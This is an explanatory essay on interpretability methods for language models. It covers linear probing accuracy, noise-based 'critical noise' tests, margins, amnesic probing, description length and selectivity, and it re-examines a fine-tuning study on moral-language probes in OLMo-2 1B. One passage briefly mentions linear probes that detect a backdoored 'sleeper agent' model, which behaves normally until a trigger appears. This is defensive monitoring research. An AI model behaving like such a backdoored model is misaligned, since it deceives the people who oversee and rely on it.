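# Probing accuracy and robustness profiles: why a representation can stay linearly decodable while its functional sensitivity changes

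## What does a linear probe show, and what does a perturbation test show?

Researchers use probing to find out what information a neural network carries internally. They pick a property of the input, such as whether a sentence describes a wrong, and train a small classifier to predict it from the network's intermediate values. If the classifier also succeeds on new examples, the property is readable at that point in the network. In a perturbation test, researchers alter those same values and measure what changes. The two methods often appear together, sometimes in one experiment, and it is easy to mistake what one shows for what the other shows.

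A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns each token a vector, which is a list of numbers. It passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes new vectors from those of the layer below, and the last layer's vectors yield probabilities for the next token. The vector a layer computes for a given input is called an activation, or hidden state. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) looked for people's years of birth in the activations of Llama-2-7B, which each hold 4,096 numbers. A property is usually spread over many of these numbers, so we need a tool to find it.

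### Training and scoring a probe

*When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) uses 240 pairs of sentences to study moral language in OLMo-2 1B, a small open language model with 16 layers. Each pair has one morally loaded sentence and one neutral sentence that differ in a single word, such as "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman".

Reblitz-Richardson ran every sentence through the model and, at each layer, averaged the vectors of its tokens. That leaves one activation $h$ per sentence and layer. The probe for that layer computes a single score,

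$$s = w^\top h + b,$$

where $w$ is a list of weights as long as $h$, and $b$ is one further number. A positive score counts as "morally loaded", a negative one as "neutral". Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ over 50 passes through the training sentences, so as to shrink the mismatch between the scores and the correct labels. The language model itself stays exactly as it was. Then come the sentences that the researcher kept back. The share of them that the probe classifies correctly is its probing accuracy, and on balanced pairs like these guessing would give 50 per cent.

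The probe is linear because it multiplies each entry of $h$ by a fixed weight and adds the results. The points where $s = 0$ form a flat boundary through the space of activations, and the probe does well if this boundary mostly separates the loaded sentences from the others. The probe is deliberately kept linear because a more flexible classifier could compute the property from other information in the activation, and its success would then be evidence about the classifier as much as about the network.

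After 4,000 steps of OLMo-2 1B's initial training, probing accuracy on the moral pairs averaged about 95 per cent across the model's 16 layers.

### What high accuracy licenses

A probe score of 95 per cent supports only the claim that the property is linearly available, meaning that a weighted sum of the activation's entries is enough to recover it.

Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced the word "probe" and the reasoning behind it in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, though by 2015 researchers had begun training classifiers on activations to look for linguistic properties. Alain and Bengio worked with image classifiers and wanted to know whether each layer held any information about a chosen factor. They compared their probes to thermometers, which take readings at many places without influencing what they measure.

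A linear probe measures whether a weighted sum of a layer's activations can pick out a property, which is more specific than whether the layer contains information about it. Alain and Bengio's results on ResNet-50, an image classifier, show the difference. Their probes' error fell almost without interruption from 99 per cent at the input to 31 per cent at the last block. The error fell because the layers put information about the correct label into a form that a weighted sum could pick out. They could not have added such information, because each layer computes its output from the layer below and, by the data processing inequality, cannot hold more information about the label than that layer did.

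A probe can reach high accuracy even if the network has learned nothing. Alain and Bengio also probed a small network for handwritten digits before training, when its weights were still random. A linear classifier made about 8 per cent errors on the raw images, but only about 2 per cent on the activations of the random layers. Those layers were not computing digit identity for a purpose, so a probe's accuracy means little without a baseline. One baseline is the same probe on an untrained copy of the network. Another is a control task, in which the researcher gives the inputs random labels and checks how well a probe can learn them. A third, for text, is a classifier that sees only which words a sentence contains.

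Training raised the average accuracy of probes on the moral pairs in OLMo-2 1B from 59 to 95 per cent. But Reblitz-Richardson found that a classifier that only counts words, without using a language model, reaches 86 per cent on the same pairs. Much of what the probe detects could be the presence of words like "betrayed". Reblitz-Richardson therefore treats early success on these pairs as evidence about moral vocabulary, not moral reasoning.

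Low accuracy can also mislead. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained on the moves of the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white stone were only 62 to 75 per cent accurate. Relabelling the stones as "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player to move, raised accuracy to 99 per cent. The activations already contained the state of the board, and the low scores came from the choice of labels.

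Probe accuracy doesn't show whether the model uses the information the probe decodes. Suppose a probe separates "betrayed" from "greeted" perfectly at layer 10. The model has to retain information about the verb for purposes such as grammar and predicting how the story continues, and this also preserves whatever correlates with the verb. The later layers may not use the moral difference at all.

Reviewers have raised this problem for years. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) described the method's shortcomings as well as its successes, and the caution has since become something like a rule. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks, notes that an activation can encode "leftover" information from earlier processing that no later computation uses. It lists showing that a property is present and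 generating hypotheses for causal tests as appropriate uses of probing, and claiming that the model uses the property as an inappropriate one.

There is some reason to doubt that probing can compare "encoding strength" across layers, a use that Barez and colleagues accept. If accuracy is near 95 per cent at every layer, it can hardly rank them. Even a difference between 80 and 90 per cent only reflects how many examples fall on the right side of the probe's boundary, which need not track how far from it they fall.

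Some uses of a probe require only that a signal be readable. The same survey describes probes that detect a "sleeper agent", a model that researchers trained to behave normally until a trigger appears in its input. A simple linear detector separated triggered from ordinary inputs almost perfectly. That is enough for an alarm, which works whether or not the signal causes the behaviour, but explaining why the model misbehaves also requires evidence about the cause.

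Lee and colleagues describe the distinction using two arrows. The arrow from the input to the activation concerns how a representation forms, and probes test claims about this process. The arrow from the activation to the output concerns how the model uses the representation, and evidence about that requires changing the activation and running the rest of the model.

### Perturbation tests

A perturbation test is any test that alters activations and measures what changes. The results can mean very different things, depending on what the researcher altered and where they looked for an effect.

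Reblitz-Richardson introduced a test called "fragility", which measures how much noise stored activations can take before a probe's accuracy drops. The researcher runs the model once, saves the activations, and trains the probe on clean ones. The researcher then adds increasing amounts of random noise to the saved activations of the test sentences and applies the same probe at each level, until accuracy falls below a set threshold (60 per cent in that paper). This noise level is called the critical noise, written σ*. The farther the activation for a sentence such as "She betrayed the woman" lies from the probe's decision boundary, the more noise it takes to flip the probe's classification.

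The test adds noise to saved activations after the language model has finished running, so no later layer processes the noisy activations and no next-token probability changes. A low σ* therefore describes the saved activations and the probe together.

**Noise during a forward pass, scored by the output.** A forward pass is one run of the network from input to output. Ren, Luo and Li (2026), in *APEX*, add random noise to the activations at each layer while the network is running, and record which answer comes out. They repeat the run many times with fresh noise. Their "escape noise" is the smallest noise level at which the network gives its original answer in no more than half of the runs. (Reblitz-Richardson describes it as the level at which the output no longer depends on the input, which is a much stronger condition.)

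Ren and colleagues tested image classifiers, not language models. For one typical picture of a horse, "horse" remained the dominant answer at a noise level of 0.2, whereas the answer for an untypical horse began shifting to "bird" or "aeroplane" at lower noise. Average escape noise also fell steadily as they trained networks on larger shares of randomly assigned labels. These results show the network's behaviour, which the stored-activation test cannot measure, but they don't concern any specific property that the network represents. The noise pushes in every direction, so in an activation of 4,096 numbers, any single direction receives on average 1/4,096 of the noise's squared size. An output that holds steady under such noise could still depend heavily on the direction that separates "betrayed" from "greeted".

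**Targeted removal or replacement, scored by the output.** Here the researcher alters the activation only where a probe has located the property. Barez and colleagues give the standard calculation for a method called amnesic probing, which dates from 2021. With $w$ the probe's weights, the researcher replaces $h$ by

$$\tilde h = h - \frac{h^\top w}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\, w .$$

Multiplying out gives $w^\top \tilde h = 0$ for every sentence. The probe's score is then always $b$, so the probe can no longer tell "betrayed" from "greeted". The later layers run on $\tilde h$ in place of $h$, and the researcher checks whether the model's output gets worse. A related technique, activation patching, replaces the part of one sentence's activation that lies along $w$ with the same part from a second sentence, to see whether the output moves towards that of the second. Both techniques are interventions,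 meaning that they alter part of an activation during a forward pass and let the model continue.

Interventions come closest to testing whether a model uses a property, but they are more informative when they have an effect than when they don't. If the output gets worse after a clean removal, the model was relying on what the researcher removed. If the output doesn't change, the model may never have used the property, or it may hold a second copy elsewhere that serves the same function. Removals are often not clean, because subtracting one direction can leave traces of the property behind. It can also damage another property that shares the direction, and then even a large effect is hard to attribute.

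### Three quantities

We can split the network into two parts at the layer under study. The lower part maps an input $x$ to an activation $h$, and the upper part, $F$, maps $h$ to the model's output $F(h)$. The probe also takes $h$ as input, but it has no effect on the model's output.

*Probing accuracy* is the share of held-out examples for which the sign of $w^\top h + b$ matches the label.

*The probe's noise tolerance*, measured by critical noise, is how much random noise $\varepsilon$ a researcher can add to the representation $h$ before the sign of $w^\top (h+\varepsilon) + b$ matches the label too rarely.

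*Functional sensitivity* is how much the model's own output changes when an activation changes in a given direction. It is the difference between $F(h + \delta)$ and $F(h)$, where $\delta$ is a chosen change to the activation $h$. Emneby and colleagues measure something very close to it, which they call "causal operativity", the average change in output when one input's value along a direction replaces another's.

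$F$ occurs only in the definition of functional sensitivity, so replacing or deleting the upper layers would not change the probe's accuracy or its noise tolerance at the cut. Measuring functional sensitivity does not require a probe. A researcher may use one to choose the direction of $\delta$, but the size of the effect depends on how the upper layers process it. A probe can be highly accurate even when the perturbation has almost no effect on the output, as Emneby and colleagues found for a birth-year probe in Llama-2-7B. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) describes a related gap, for a truthfulness probe, between the features that align with the probe and those that drive the model's behaviour.

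### Fine-tuning and LoRA

The distinction matters most when a model changes. Fine-tuning is the further training of a trained model on a narrower dataset, such as a collection of fables or medical notes. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight in the network. *LoRA* (2021) introduced a variant that requires less computing power and memory. It freezes the original weights and trains small additions to chosen weight matrices, each the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-16 addition has about 131,000 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million.

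Either kind of fine-tuning can change the layers below the cut, above it, or both. A probe trained before fine-tuning and again afterwards can detect only changes below the cut.

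## How can noise tolerance change when probing accuracy does not?

Fine-tuning can move activations closer to a probe's boundary without pushing any of them across it. The probe then classifies every sentence as it did before, so probing accuracy stays the same, but less noise is enough to change a classification. The amount of noise needed depends on how far each activation lies from the boundary.

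### From distance to accuracy under noise

Let $y$ be $+1$ for a morally loaded sentence and $-1$ for a neutral one. The margin of an example is its signed distance from the boundary,

$$\gamma = \frac{y\,(w^\top h + b)}{\lVert w\rVert},$$

where $\lVert w\rVert$ is the length of the probe's weight vector. The margin is positive when the probe classifies the example correctly and negative when it doesn't. We divide by $\lVert w\rVert$ because doubling both $w$ and $b$ doubles every score but leaves the boundary in the same place. The margins don't change either.

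Now keep the probe frozen and add noise $\varepsilon$ to the activation. Each entry of $\varepsilon$ is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$. The score changes by $w^\top\varepsilon$, which is a weighted sum of normal draws and so is itself normal, with standard deviation $\sigma\lVert w\rVert$. After division by $\lVert w\rVert$, the noisy margin is $\gamma + \sigma z$, where $z$ is a draw from the standard normal distribution. The probe still answers correctly if this number is positive, which happens with probability

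$$P(\text{correct}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\gamma}{\sigma}\right).$$

Here $\Phi(x)$ is the chance that a standard normal draw falls below $x$. It equals 0.5 at $x=0$, about 0.84 at $x=1$ and about 0.98 at $x=2$. So with noise of size 1, the probe correctly classifies an example with a margin of 1 about 84 per cent of the time. With any amount of noise, it correctly classifies an example exactly on the boundary half the time.

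Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) give the same relation in reverse in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*. They calculate the distance to a linear classifier's boundary, $-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$, from its error rate $\mu$ in noise of size $\sigma$. An error rate of 1 per cent at $\sigma = 0.1$ means the boundary is about 0.23 away.

The number of dimensions in the activation does not appear in the formula, because only the part of the noise along $w$ can change the score. This makes noise tolerance easy to overrate. Ford and colleagues point out that for an image of 3,072 numbers, noise with $\sigma = 0.1$ typically has a total length of about 5.5, more than 20 times the distance to the nearest error in their example. The gap is wider in an activation of 4,096 numbers. With a margin of 1, the probe is still right 60 per cent of the time when the noise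 vector is about 250 units long, but a push of slightly more than one unit directly toward the boundary always flips the answer.

To get accuracy over a whole test set of $n$ examples, we average:

$$A(\sigma) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Phi\!\left(\frac{\gamma_i}{\sigma}\right).$$

As $\sigma$ shrinks to zero, each term goes to 1 if the margin is positive and to 0 if it is negative. Clean accuracy is therefore the share of margins that are positive, regardless of their size. At any noise level above zero, accuracy also depends on how large the margins are.

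The formula assumes two classes and noise of equal strength in every direction, but neither assumption is essential. If the noise has covariance matrix $\Sigma$, its standard deviation along $w$, $\lVert\sqrt{\Sigma}\,w\rVert / \lVert w\rVert$, replaces $\sigma$. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform $\ell_p$ and Gaussian noise* (2018) bounds a linear classifier's noise tolerance, relative to an input's distance from the boundary, by multiples of the inverse of this standard deviation. With three or more classes, there is a boundary between each pair, and one noisy activation can cross several at once. *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness* (2023) accounts for this overlap with a multivariate version of $\Phi$. It also extends the result to noise that isn't normal, if the noise has many independent entries and none dominates.

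### Critical noise in numbers

Reblitz-Richardson sets the accuracy threshold for critical noise, $\sigma^*$, at 0.6, which is 0.1 above chance for two balanced classes. The original test uses only five noise levels: 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3 and 10. If accuracy is still at least 0.6 at the highest level, the test records $\sigma^*$ as 10.

If every example has the same margin $\gamma$, we can solve $A(\sigma^*) = 0.6$ directly. The formula gives $\gamma/\sigma^* = \Phi^{-1}(0.6) \approx 0.253$, so $\sigma^* \approx 3.95\,\gamma$. The margins in the table are invented for illustration, and the other columns are calculated from the formula, not measured on a model.

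| Margins of the test examples | Clean accuracy | Exact σ* | Result on the five-level grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| all +1 | 100% | 3.95 | 10 |
| all +0.25 | 100% | 0.99 | 1 |
| 75% at +1, 25% at −1 | 75% | 1.91 | 3 |
| all +0.5 | 100% | 1.97 | 3 |
| 90% at +0.01, 10% at +10 | 100% | 0.07 | 0.1 |

Shrinking every margin from 1 to 0.25 leaves clean accuracy at 100 per cent and cuts critical noise to a quarter. This is the basic way in which noise tolerance can change while accuracy doesn't. (The grid turns the fourfold difference into a tenfold one.)

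Critical noise also depends on clean accuracy. It falls from 3.95 to 1.91 when a quarter of the examples have a margin of $-1$, although every activation is still one unit from the boundary. Noise moves the probe's expected accuracy on each example towards 50 per cent, so the probe sometimes gets the misclassified examples right by chance. At every noise level, an example at $+1$ and another at $-1$ together contribute exactly one correct answer on average. The misclassified quarter therefore offsets an equal number of correctly classified examples, and only the remaining half of the examples can raise accuracy above 50 per cent.

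Clean accuracy differs by 25 percentage points between that mixed case and the case where every margin is 0.5, but critical noise is almost the same. Studies should therefore report both measures, because a study that reported only critical noise could miss a large change in accuracy.

There is a simple reason why these two cases come out so close. For small $x$, $\Phi(x)$ is approximately $\tfrac12 + x/\sqrt{2\pi}$. If the noise is large compared with the margins, accuracy under noise is then approximately

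$$A(\sigma) \approx \frac12 + \frac{\bar\gamma}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}},$$

where $\bar\gamma$ is the average signed margin. Setting this equal to 0.6 gives $\sigma^* \approx 4\bar\gamma$. Reblitz-Richardson does not state this rule, but it follows from the choice of 0.6 as the threshold. Since 0.6 is so close to chance, the test usually has to add noise much larger than a typical margin, and at that level only the average still matters.

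The rule fails when a few examples have very large margins. In the table's last row, the average margin is about 1, so the rule predicts a critical noise of 4. The true value is 0.07, because nine in ten examples lie almost on the boundary and the remaining tenth are too few to keep accuracy above 0.6.

As Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges, if clean accuracy is already below 0.6, the test returns the lowest noise level on the grid whatever the margins are. During the first steps of training, part of any rise in critical noise therefore occurs only because accuracy has crossed that threshold.

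### Does redundancy add anything?

Reblitz-Richardson gives two reasons why a representation might tolerate noise: a wide margin and redundancy. Redundancy means that the model encodes the property in many directions at once, so noise that ruins one of them leaves others intact. The paper adds that critical noise cannot separate the two contributions. We can see why with a simple model.

Suppose that a loaded sentence has the value $+a$ in each of $k$ coordinates of the activation, a neutral sentence has $-a$ in each, and nothing else differs. The best probe gives these coordinates equal weight. With weights of 1, the signed score is $ka$ and the length of $w$ is $\sqrt{k}$, so the margin is

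$$\gamma = \frac{ka}{\sqrt{k}} = a\sqrt{k}.$$

Repeating a signal 16 times therefore multiplies the margin by four. *Trade-offs between membership privacy & adversarially robust learning* (2020) derives the same square-root rule for classes that are already noisy. When each of $d$ independent coordinates has mean $\pm\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, a classifier that sums them is correct with probability $\Phi(\sqrt{d}\,\mu/\sigma)$.

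A signal of size 1 in a single coordinate and a signal of size 0.25 repeated in 16 coordinates both give a margin of 1 and a critical noise of 3.95. More noise testing would not tell them apart, because we can rotate the activation space to put the 16-coordinate signal in a single coordinate, and rotation does not change noise that is equally strong in every direction. For a linear probe, this kind of redundancy is just another way to get a wide margin.

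Deleting coordinates would distinguish a property encoded in a single coordinate from one spread across 16. Deleting the single coordinate removes the property, but if we delete one of the 16, a fresh probe on the other 15 still has a margin of about 0.97. Testing for redundancy in the everyday sense, where losing one copy does little harm, therefore requires removing something.

The square-root rule also depends on how the noise varies across coordinates and on how many of them the probe uses. If the same random number is added to all 16 coordinates, summing them cancels none of the noise, so 16 copies tolerate no more noise than one. If the probe uses only one of the 16, its margin is 0.25 and its critical noise is 0.99, although a probe using all 16 could reach 3.95.

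### Is critical noise more than a summary of the margins?

For a frozen linear probe and normal noise of equal strength in every direction, we can calculate accuracy at every noise level from the probe's margins. Drawing random noise instead adds only sampling error. In an addendum to the paper, Reblitz-Richardson uses the margins to compute critical noise in closed form, without a grid of noise levels or an upper cap. The addendum uses this method to recheck the comparison of models fine-tuned on three corpora.

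I don't think this makes critical noise useless, since clean accuracy also summarizes the margins, and more crudely. But a histogram of the margins would show more than either number, including cases where a few examples far from the boundary hide many close to it. The researcher has already computed the scores needed for the histogram.

The margins depend on which probe the researcher trained. Many boundaries may separate the same two sets of activations perfectly, with margins of different widths. Lee and colleagues argue that a claim about a linear representation is well defined only relative to a model, a location in it, a definition of the feature and a dataset. For a claim about critical noise, we also have to specify the probe and how it was trained.

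Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) show in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* what happens when gradient descent is used to fit logistic regression, the standard method for linear probes, to classes that a boundary can separate perfectly. The direction of $w$ converges to the one with the widest possible margin for the closest examples, but it does so extremely slowly, continuing long after training error has reached zero. Reblitz-Richardson used Adam, a different optimiser, so the theorem does not cover those probes exactly. Still, there is no reason to assume that their 50 passes of training give the widest margin, and two probes that stop at different points can give the same activations different critical noise.

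*DirectProbe* (2021) avoids this dependence by solving for the widest margin directly. It groups activations into clusters that each contain a single label, then measures the gap between clusters with a linear support vector machine, a classifier that maximises the margin. On the last layer of BERT, an early transformer language model, fine-tuning for part-of-speech tagging increased the smallest gap between differently labelled clusters from 0.30 to 0.77, while the best classifier's accuracy rose only from 93.6 to 96.0 per cent. For the semantic roles of prepositions, the gap grew from 0.78 to 4.23 and accuracy rose from 77.5 to 81.6 per cent.

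These results suggest that margins in a real network can change a lot while accuracy changes little. However, accuracy did not stay exactly constant in any of them, and the gaps are in raw units, so part of the increase could come from larger activations overall. Zhou and Srikumar (2021), in *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT*, followed the clusters through fine-tuning and found that they moved in different directions and by different amounts, so the change was more than a uniform stretching. They conjecture that wider gaps improve generalisation because more boundaries then fit between the labels. If they are right, margins and held-out accuracy are linked in practice, even though the formula lets them change separately.

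The smallest gap also depends on the few examples nearest the boundary, whereas critical noise at a threshold of 0.6 usually follows the average gap. Fine-tuning could widen one of these gaps and narrow the other.

### Probe loss

Accuracy is not the only number that a trained probe provides. Training minimises a loss, and for logistic regression the average loss is

$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln\!\left(1 + e^{-\lVert w\rVert\gamma_i}\right).$$

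The loss depends on the sizes of the margins, so it can keep falling after accuracy reaches 100 per cent. It also depends on $\lVert w\rVert$, which has no effect on the boundary. When $\lVert w\rVert$ is 4, the loss is about 0.018 if every margin is 1 and about 0.31 if every margin is 0.25, so it reflects the narrower margins. But when $\lVert w\rVert$ is 16, the loss for the narrower margins is also about 0.018.

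*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatment of the theory of deep learning, describes how, late in training on separable data, the optimiser mostly makes the weight vector $w$ longer while slowly turning its direction. No finite $w$ minimises the loss, because lengthening a $w$ that separates the data always lowers it. The length that a researcher reports therefore depends partly on when training stopped.

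Longer training can raise the loss on held-out examples without changing any classification. A misclassified example with a margin of $-1$ adds about 4 to the summed loss when $\lVert w\rVert$ is 4, and about 16 when $\lVert w\rVert$ is 16. Soudry and colleagues observe that continued training can be worthwhile even while validation loss increases. Probe loss is a reasonable guide to margins only if the researcher fixes the length of $w$, or at least uses the same training settings and a penalty on large weights throughout. Critical noise doesn't have this particular problem, because computing the margin already involves dividing by $\lVert w\rVert$.

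### Description length

Two probes may reach the same accuracy with very different amounts of effort. Voita and Titov (2020) measure that effort in bits in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*. They imagine that Alice has the activations and their labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice must send Bob the labels in as short a message as possible.

A probe shortens the message. If it assigns probability $p$ to the correct label, Alice needs $-\log_2 p$ bits to send that label, which is about 0.014 bits when $p$ is 0.99 and about 0.74 bits when $p$ is 0.6. The total over all examples is the probe's cross-entropy loss in bits. Bob also needs the probe, so the description length includes the bits needed to send it.

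Voita and Titov calculate this cost in two ways. The *variational code* treats each weight of the probe as uncertain and charges more for weights that must be precise. The *online code* never sends the weights. Alice first sends a small block of labels without any probe, and both sides train the same probe on it. Alice uses that probe to encode the next block, then both retrain on everything sent so far, and so on. With $K$ possible labels and blocks that end at $t_1 < t_2 < \dots < t_S = n$, the length is

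$$L_{\text{online}} = t_1\log_2 K \;-\; \sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\log_2 p_{\theta_i}\!\left(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid h_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\right),$$

where $\theta_i$ is the probe trained on the first $t_i$ examples. In their experiments the first block was 0.1 per cent of the data and each later one roughly doubled the total. A representation from which a probe learns quickly gets a short code.

Voita and Titov tested this on part-of-speech tagging with the language model ELMo. Probes on layers 1 and 2 reached 97.5 and 97.3 per cent accuracy. That difference is too small to trust, and the order of the two layers reversed with another random seed. The variational codes were 85 and 103 kilobits long and the online codes 96 and 115, and this ranking held across the seeds. So description length can separate representations when accuracy does not, which is what Reblitz-Richardson wants critical noise to do.

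Does it pick up the same thing? Partly, I suspect. The variational code in effect asks how much noise the weights can take, where critical noise concerns noise in the activations. For a linear probe with $b = 0$, the algebra from before shows that noise of size $\tau$ in each weight leaves an answer correct with probability

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\lVert w\rVert\,\gamma}{\tau\,\lVert h\rVert}\right).$$

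Wider margins allow less precise weights, which take fewer bits to send. But this probability depends on the margin relative to the length of the activation, so doubling every activation would double critical noise and leave the probability unchanged. The ELMo experiments also used probes with two hidden layers, to which the formula doesn't apply. Reblitz-Richardson cites description-length probing but reports no code lengths for the moral pairs, so we don't know whether critical noise detects any difference there that the older measure would have missed.

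Description lengths are comparable only for datasets of the same size. *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* (2020) points out that if the activations leave any uncertainty about the labels, every further example adds bits, so the code grows without limit. The paper proposes "surplus description length", which counts only the bits beyond those that a fixed reference predictor would need. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) objects that this requires an effectively unlimited supply of data and knowledge of the best achievable loss. It instead uses the trained predictor's test loss as the reference, which a researcher can compute for a dataset of any size.

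### Selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced control tasks, which use random labels to measure how well a probe can learn a task by itself. For part-of-speech tagging, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stays the same wherever the word occurs, so a probe can succeed only by recognising the word and memorising its tag. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

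On ELMo's first layer, a linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on real tags and 71.2 per cent on random ones, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3 and 92.8 per cent, a selectivity of only 4.5. The two probes were almost equally accurate on real tags but had very different capacities to memorise. This is a good argument for linear probes, and Barez and colleagues still treat high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes the property.

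Once accuracy on the real task is at its ceiling, however, selectivity can change only if accuracy on the control task changes, so it measures how easily the probe can memorise arbitrary labels. If every margin for the real property shrank from 1 to 0.25 and the rest of the activation stayed the same, accuracy would stay at 100 per cent, and we would have no particular reason to expect selectivity to change. Selectivity is therefore not a reliable way to detect changes in margins.

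Different probing measures can rank ELMo's two upper layers differently. Hewitt and Liang found that a linear probe on layer 2 was slightly less accurate than on layer 1, at 96.6 against 97.2 per cent, but more selective, at 31.4 against 26.0. They suggest that layer 1 may have its small lead because a probe can read word identity more easily there. Layer 2 looks better by selectivity, but layer 1 looks better by Voita and Titov's code length. Subtracting control accuracy in Voita and Titov's own results also gives layer 2 the higher selectivity, at 7.9 against 5.6. I don't see a contradiction, because a layer can make both parts of speech easy to learn and individual words easy to recognise, and only selectivity penalises it for the words.

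*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need baselines but objects to the control task. In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but in the control task it always has the same tag. The best strategy for the control task is therefore to memorise each word's tag, which makes it an odd standard for a task that depends on context.

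Later researchers have designed controls for the specific shortcuts they suspect. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's step-by-step reasoning will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with states from early in the chain, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. The paper reports selectivity as a difference in AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one. The average difference was 0.284 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, which is decent evidence that those probes detect more than position. But AUROC has a ceiling, as accuracy does, because it depends only on the order of the scores.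 Once every positive example ranks above every negative one, widening the gap between their scores doesn't change AUROC.

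## What did the fine-tuning experiment on three corpora find?

Reblitz-Richardson fine-tuned the same small language model on three collections of text. Probes for moral language reached almost the same accuracy on all three models, but on one of them, less noise was enough to lower that accuracy. The paper concludes that the choice of training text can change how robust a representation is without changing probing accuracy.

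### Three corpora and one starting point

The experiment began with OLMo-2 1B after 1,000 steps of its initial training, when it had processed about 2 billion tokens, roughly a thousandth of the finished model's total. The distinction between morally loaded and neutral sentences was still forming, and a probe on the best layer was right only about 80 per cent of the time.

The narrative corpus has 247,000 tokens of stories by Aesop, the Brothers Grimm and Andersen, in which the moral content is part of a plot. The declarative corpus has 500,000 tokens of flat statements such as "Stealing is wrong", which Reblitz-Richardson generated from seed sentences using templates. The author's toolkit, *DeepSteer* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026), includes 300 moral seed sentences. If the corpus drew on all of them, each seed accounts for nearly 1,700 tokens on average, so the corpus must be very repetitive.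 The third corpus, a control without moral content, has 420,000 tokens of Darwin.

All three runs used LoRA with rank 16 to train additions to two sets of matrices in the model's attention, the mechanism by which a token's vector takes in information from earlier tokens. One set helps determine which tokens the vector draws on, and the other determines what it takes from them. Each run lasted 1,000 steps, with two passages of 1,024 tokens per step, or about 2 million tokens. Because the corpora differ in size, the model went through the stories about eight times and the declarative statements about four times.

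Every 100 steps, Reblitz-Richardson trained new probes on the model's activations for the 240 moral and neutral sentence pairs and ran the noise test at each of the 16 layers. The table shows the final results. The number of passes is calculated from the training settings, and the other figures come from the paper.

| | Narrative | Declarative | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus size in tokens | 247,000 | 500,000 | 420,000 |
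| Passes through the corpus | 8.3 | 4.1 | 4.9 |
| Training loss, start to end | 4.3 to 4.0 | 5.5 to 1.0 | 5.0 to 4.4 |
| Peak probing accuracy | 0.740 | 0.750 | 0.750 |
| Mean critical noise | 7.38 | 5.63 | 6.94 |
| Layers with a fragility dip | 6 | 10 | 7 |

Peak probing accuracy is the highest accuracy at any layer. Mean critical noise is the average over all 16 layers. A model's robustness profile is the list of its critical noise values from the first layer to the last, and a fragility dip is a layer where that value drops below the test's maximum of 10.

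The three models' accuracies are within one percentage point of each other, but the declarative model has a lower mean critical noise and more dips than the other two. Reblitz-Richardson describes this as direct evidence that the noise test can distinguish models that accuracy cannot.

### What is a dip?

The original noise test can only return 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3 or 10, so we can work out how many layers got each score from a model's average and its number of dips. The narrative model averaged 7.375, which means ten layers scored 10 and six scored 3. The declarative model averaged 5.625, with six layers at 10 and ten at 3, and the control averaged 6.9375, with nine at 10 and seven at 3. No other combination of the five values fits both the averages and the numbers of dips.

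Every dip is therefore a layer that scored 3 instead of 10. The declarative model differs from the control by three such layers, and the control differs from the narrative model by one.

No layer scored 0.1, so the dips do not come from layers where the probe was already below the threshold without noise. But the paper's phrase "collapse under small noise" is too strong, because every probe was still at least 60 per cent accurate with noise of size 1. The grid also exaggerates small differences, since it rounds a true critical noise of 2.9 up to 3 and one of 3.1 up to 10.

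Layers close to that threshold can fall on either side of it by chance. The test set appears to hold only 96 sentences. The paper mentions 16 for each of six categories of moral content, and accuracies of 0.740 and 0.750 match 71 and 72 correct answers out of 96. Suppose a probe's expected accuracy with noise of size 3 is 62 per cent. With one random draw of noise per sentence, it could still score below 60 per cent about a third of the time, which would count as a dip.

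The starting checkpoint had dips too. Its mean critical noise on the same pairs was 7.81, which is possible only if five layers scored 3 and eleven scored 10. The narrative model therefore has one more dip than the starting checkpoint, the control two more and the declarative model five more.

### The re-analysis

In the paper's addendum, Reblitz-Richardson recalculated critical noise without the grid. The declarative model averaged 2.90, while the other two averaged 4.11 and 4.63. The declarative model still has the lowest value, so the coarse grid did not create the difference. Critical noise is roughly four times the average signed margin, so these figures correspond to average margins of about 0.7, 1.0 and 1.2.

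The difference could still come from the overall size of the activations. If fine-tuning halved every entry of every activation, the margins and critical noise would halve too, although the arrangement of the sentences relative to each other would be the same. The addendum therefore repeats the calculation with RMS normalisation, which divides activations by their root-mean-square size (the square root of the average squared entry), so that critical noise is measured relative to the size of the activations. (The paper's limitations section still lists this check as future work.) After normalisation, critical noise was 1.37 for the declarative model and 1.75 and 1.87 for the other two.

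The addendum also estimates the paired difference between the narrative and declarative models at 1.34 before normalisation (interval 0.24 to 2.47) and 0.44 afterwards (interval 0.01 to 0.91). Reblitz-Richardson concludes that normalisation removes about two-thirds of the gap.

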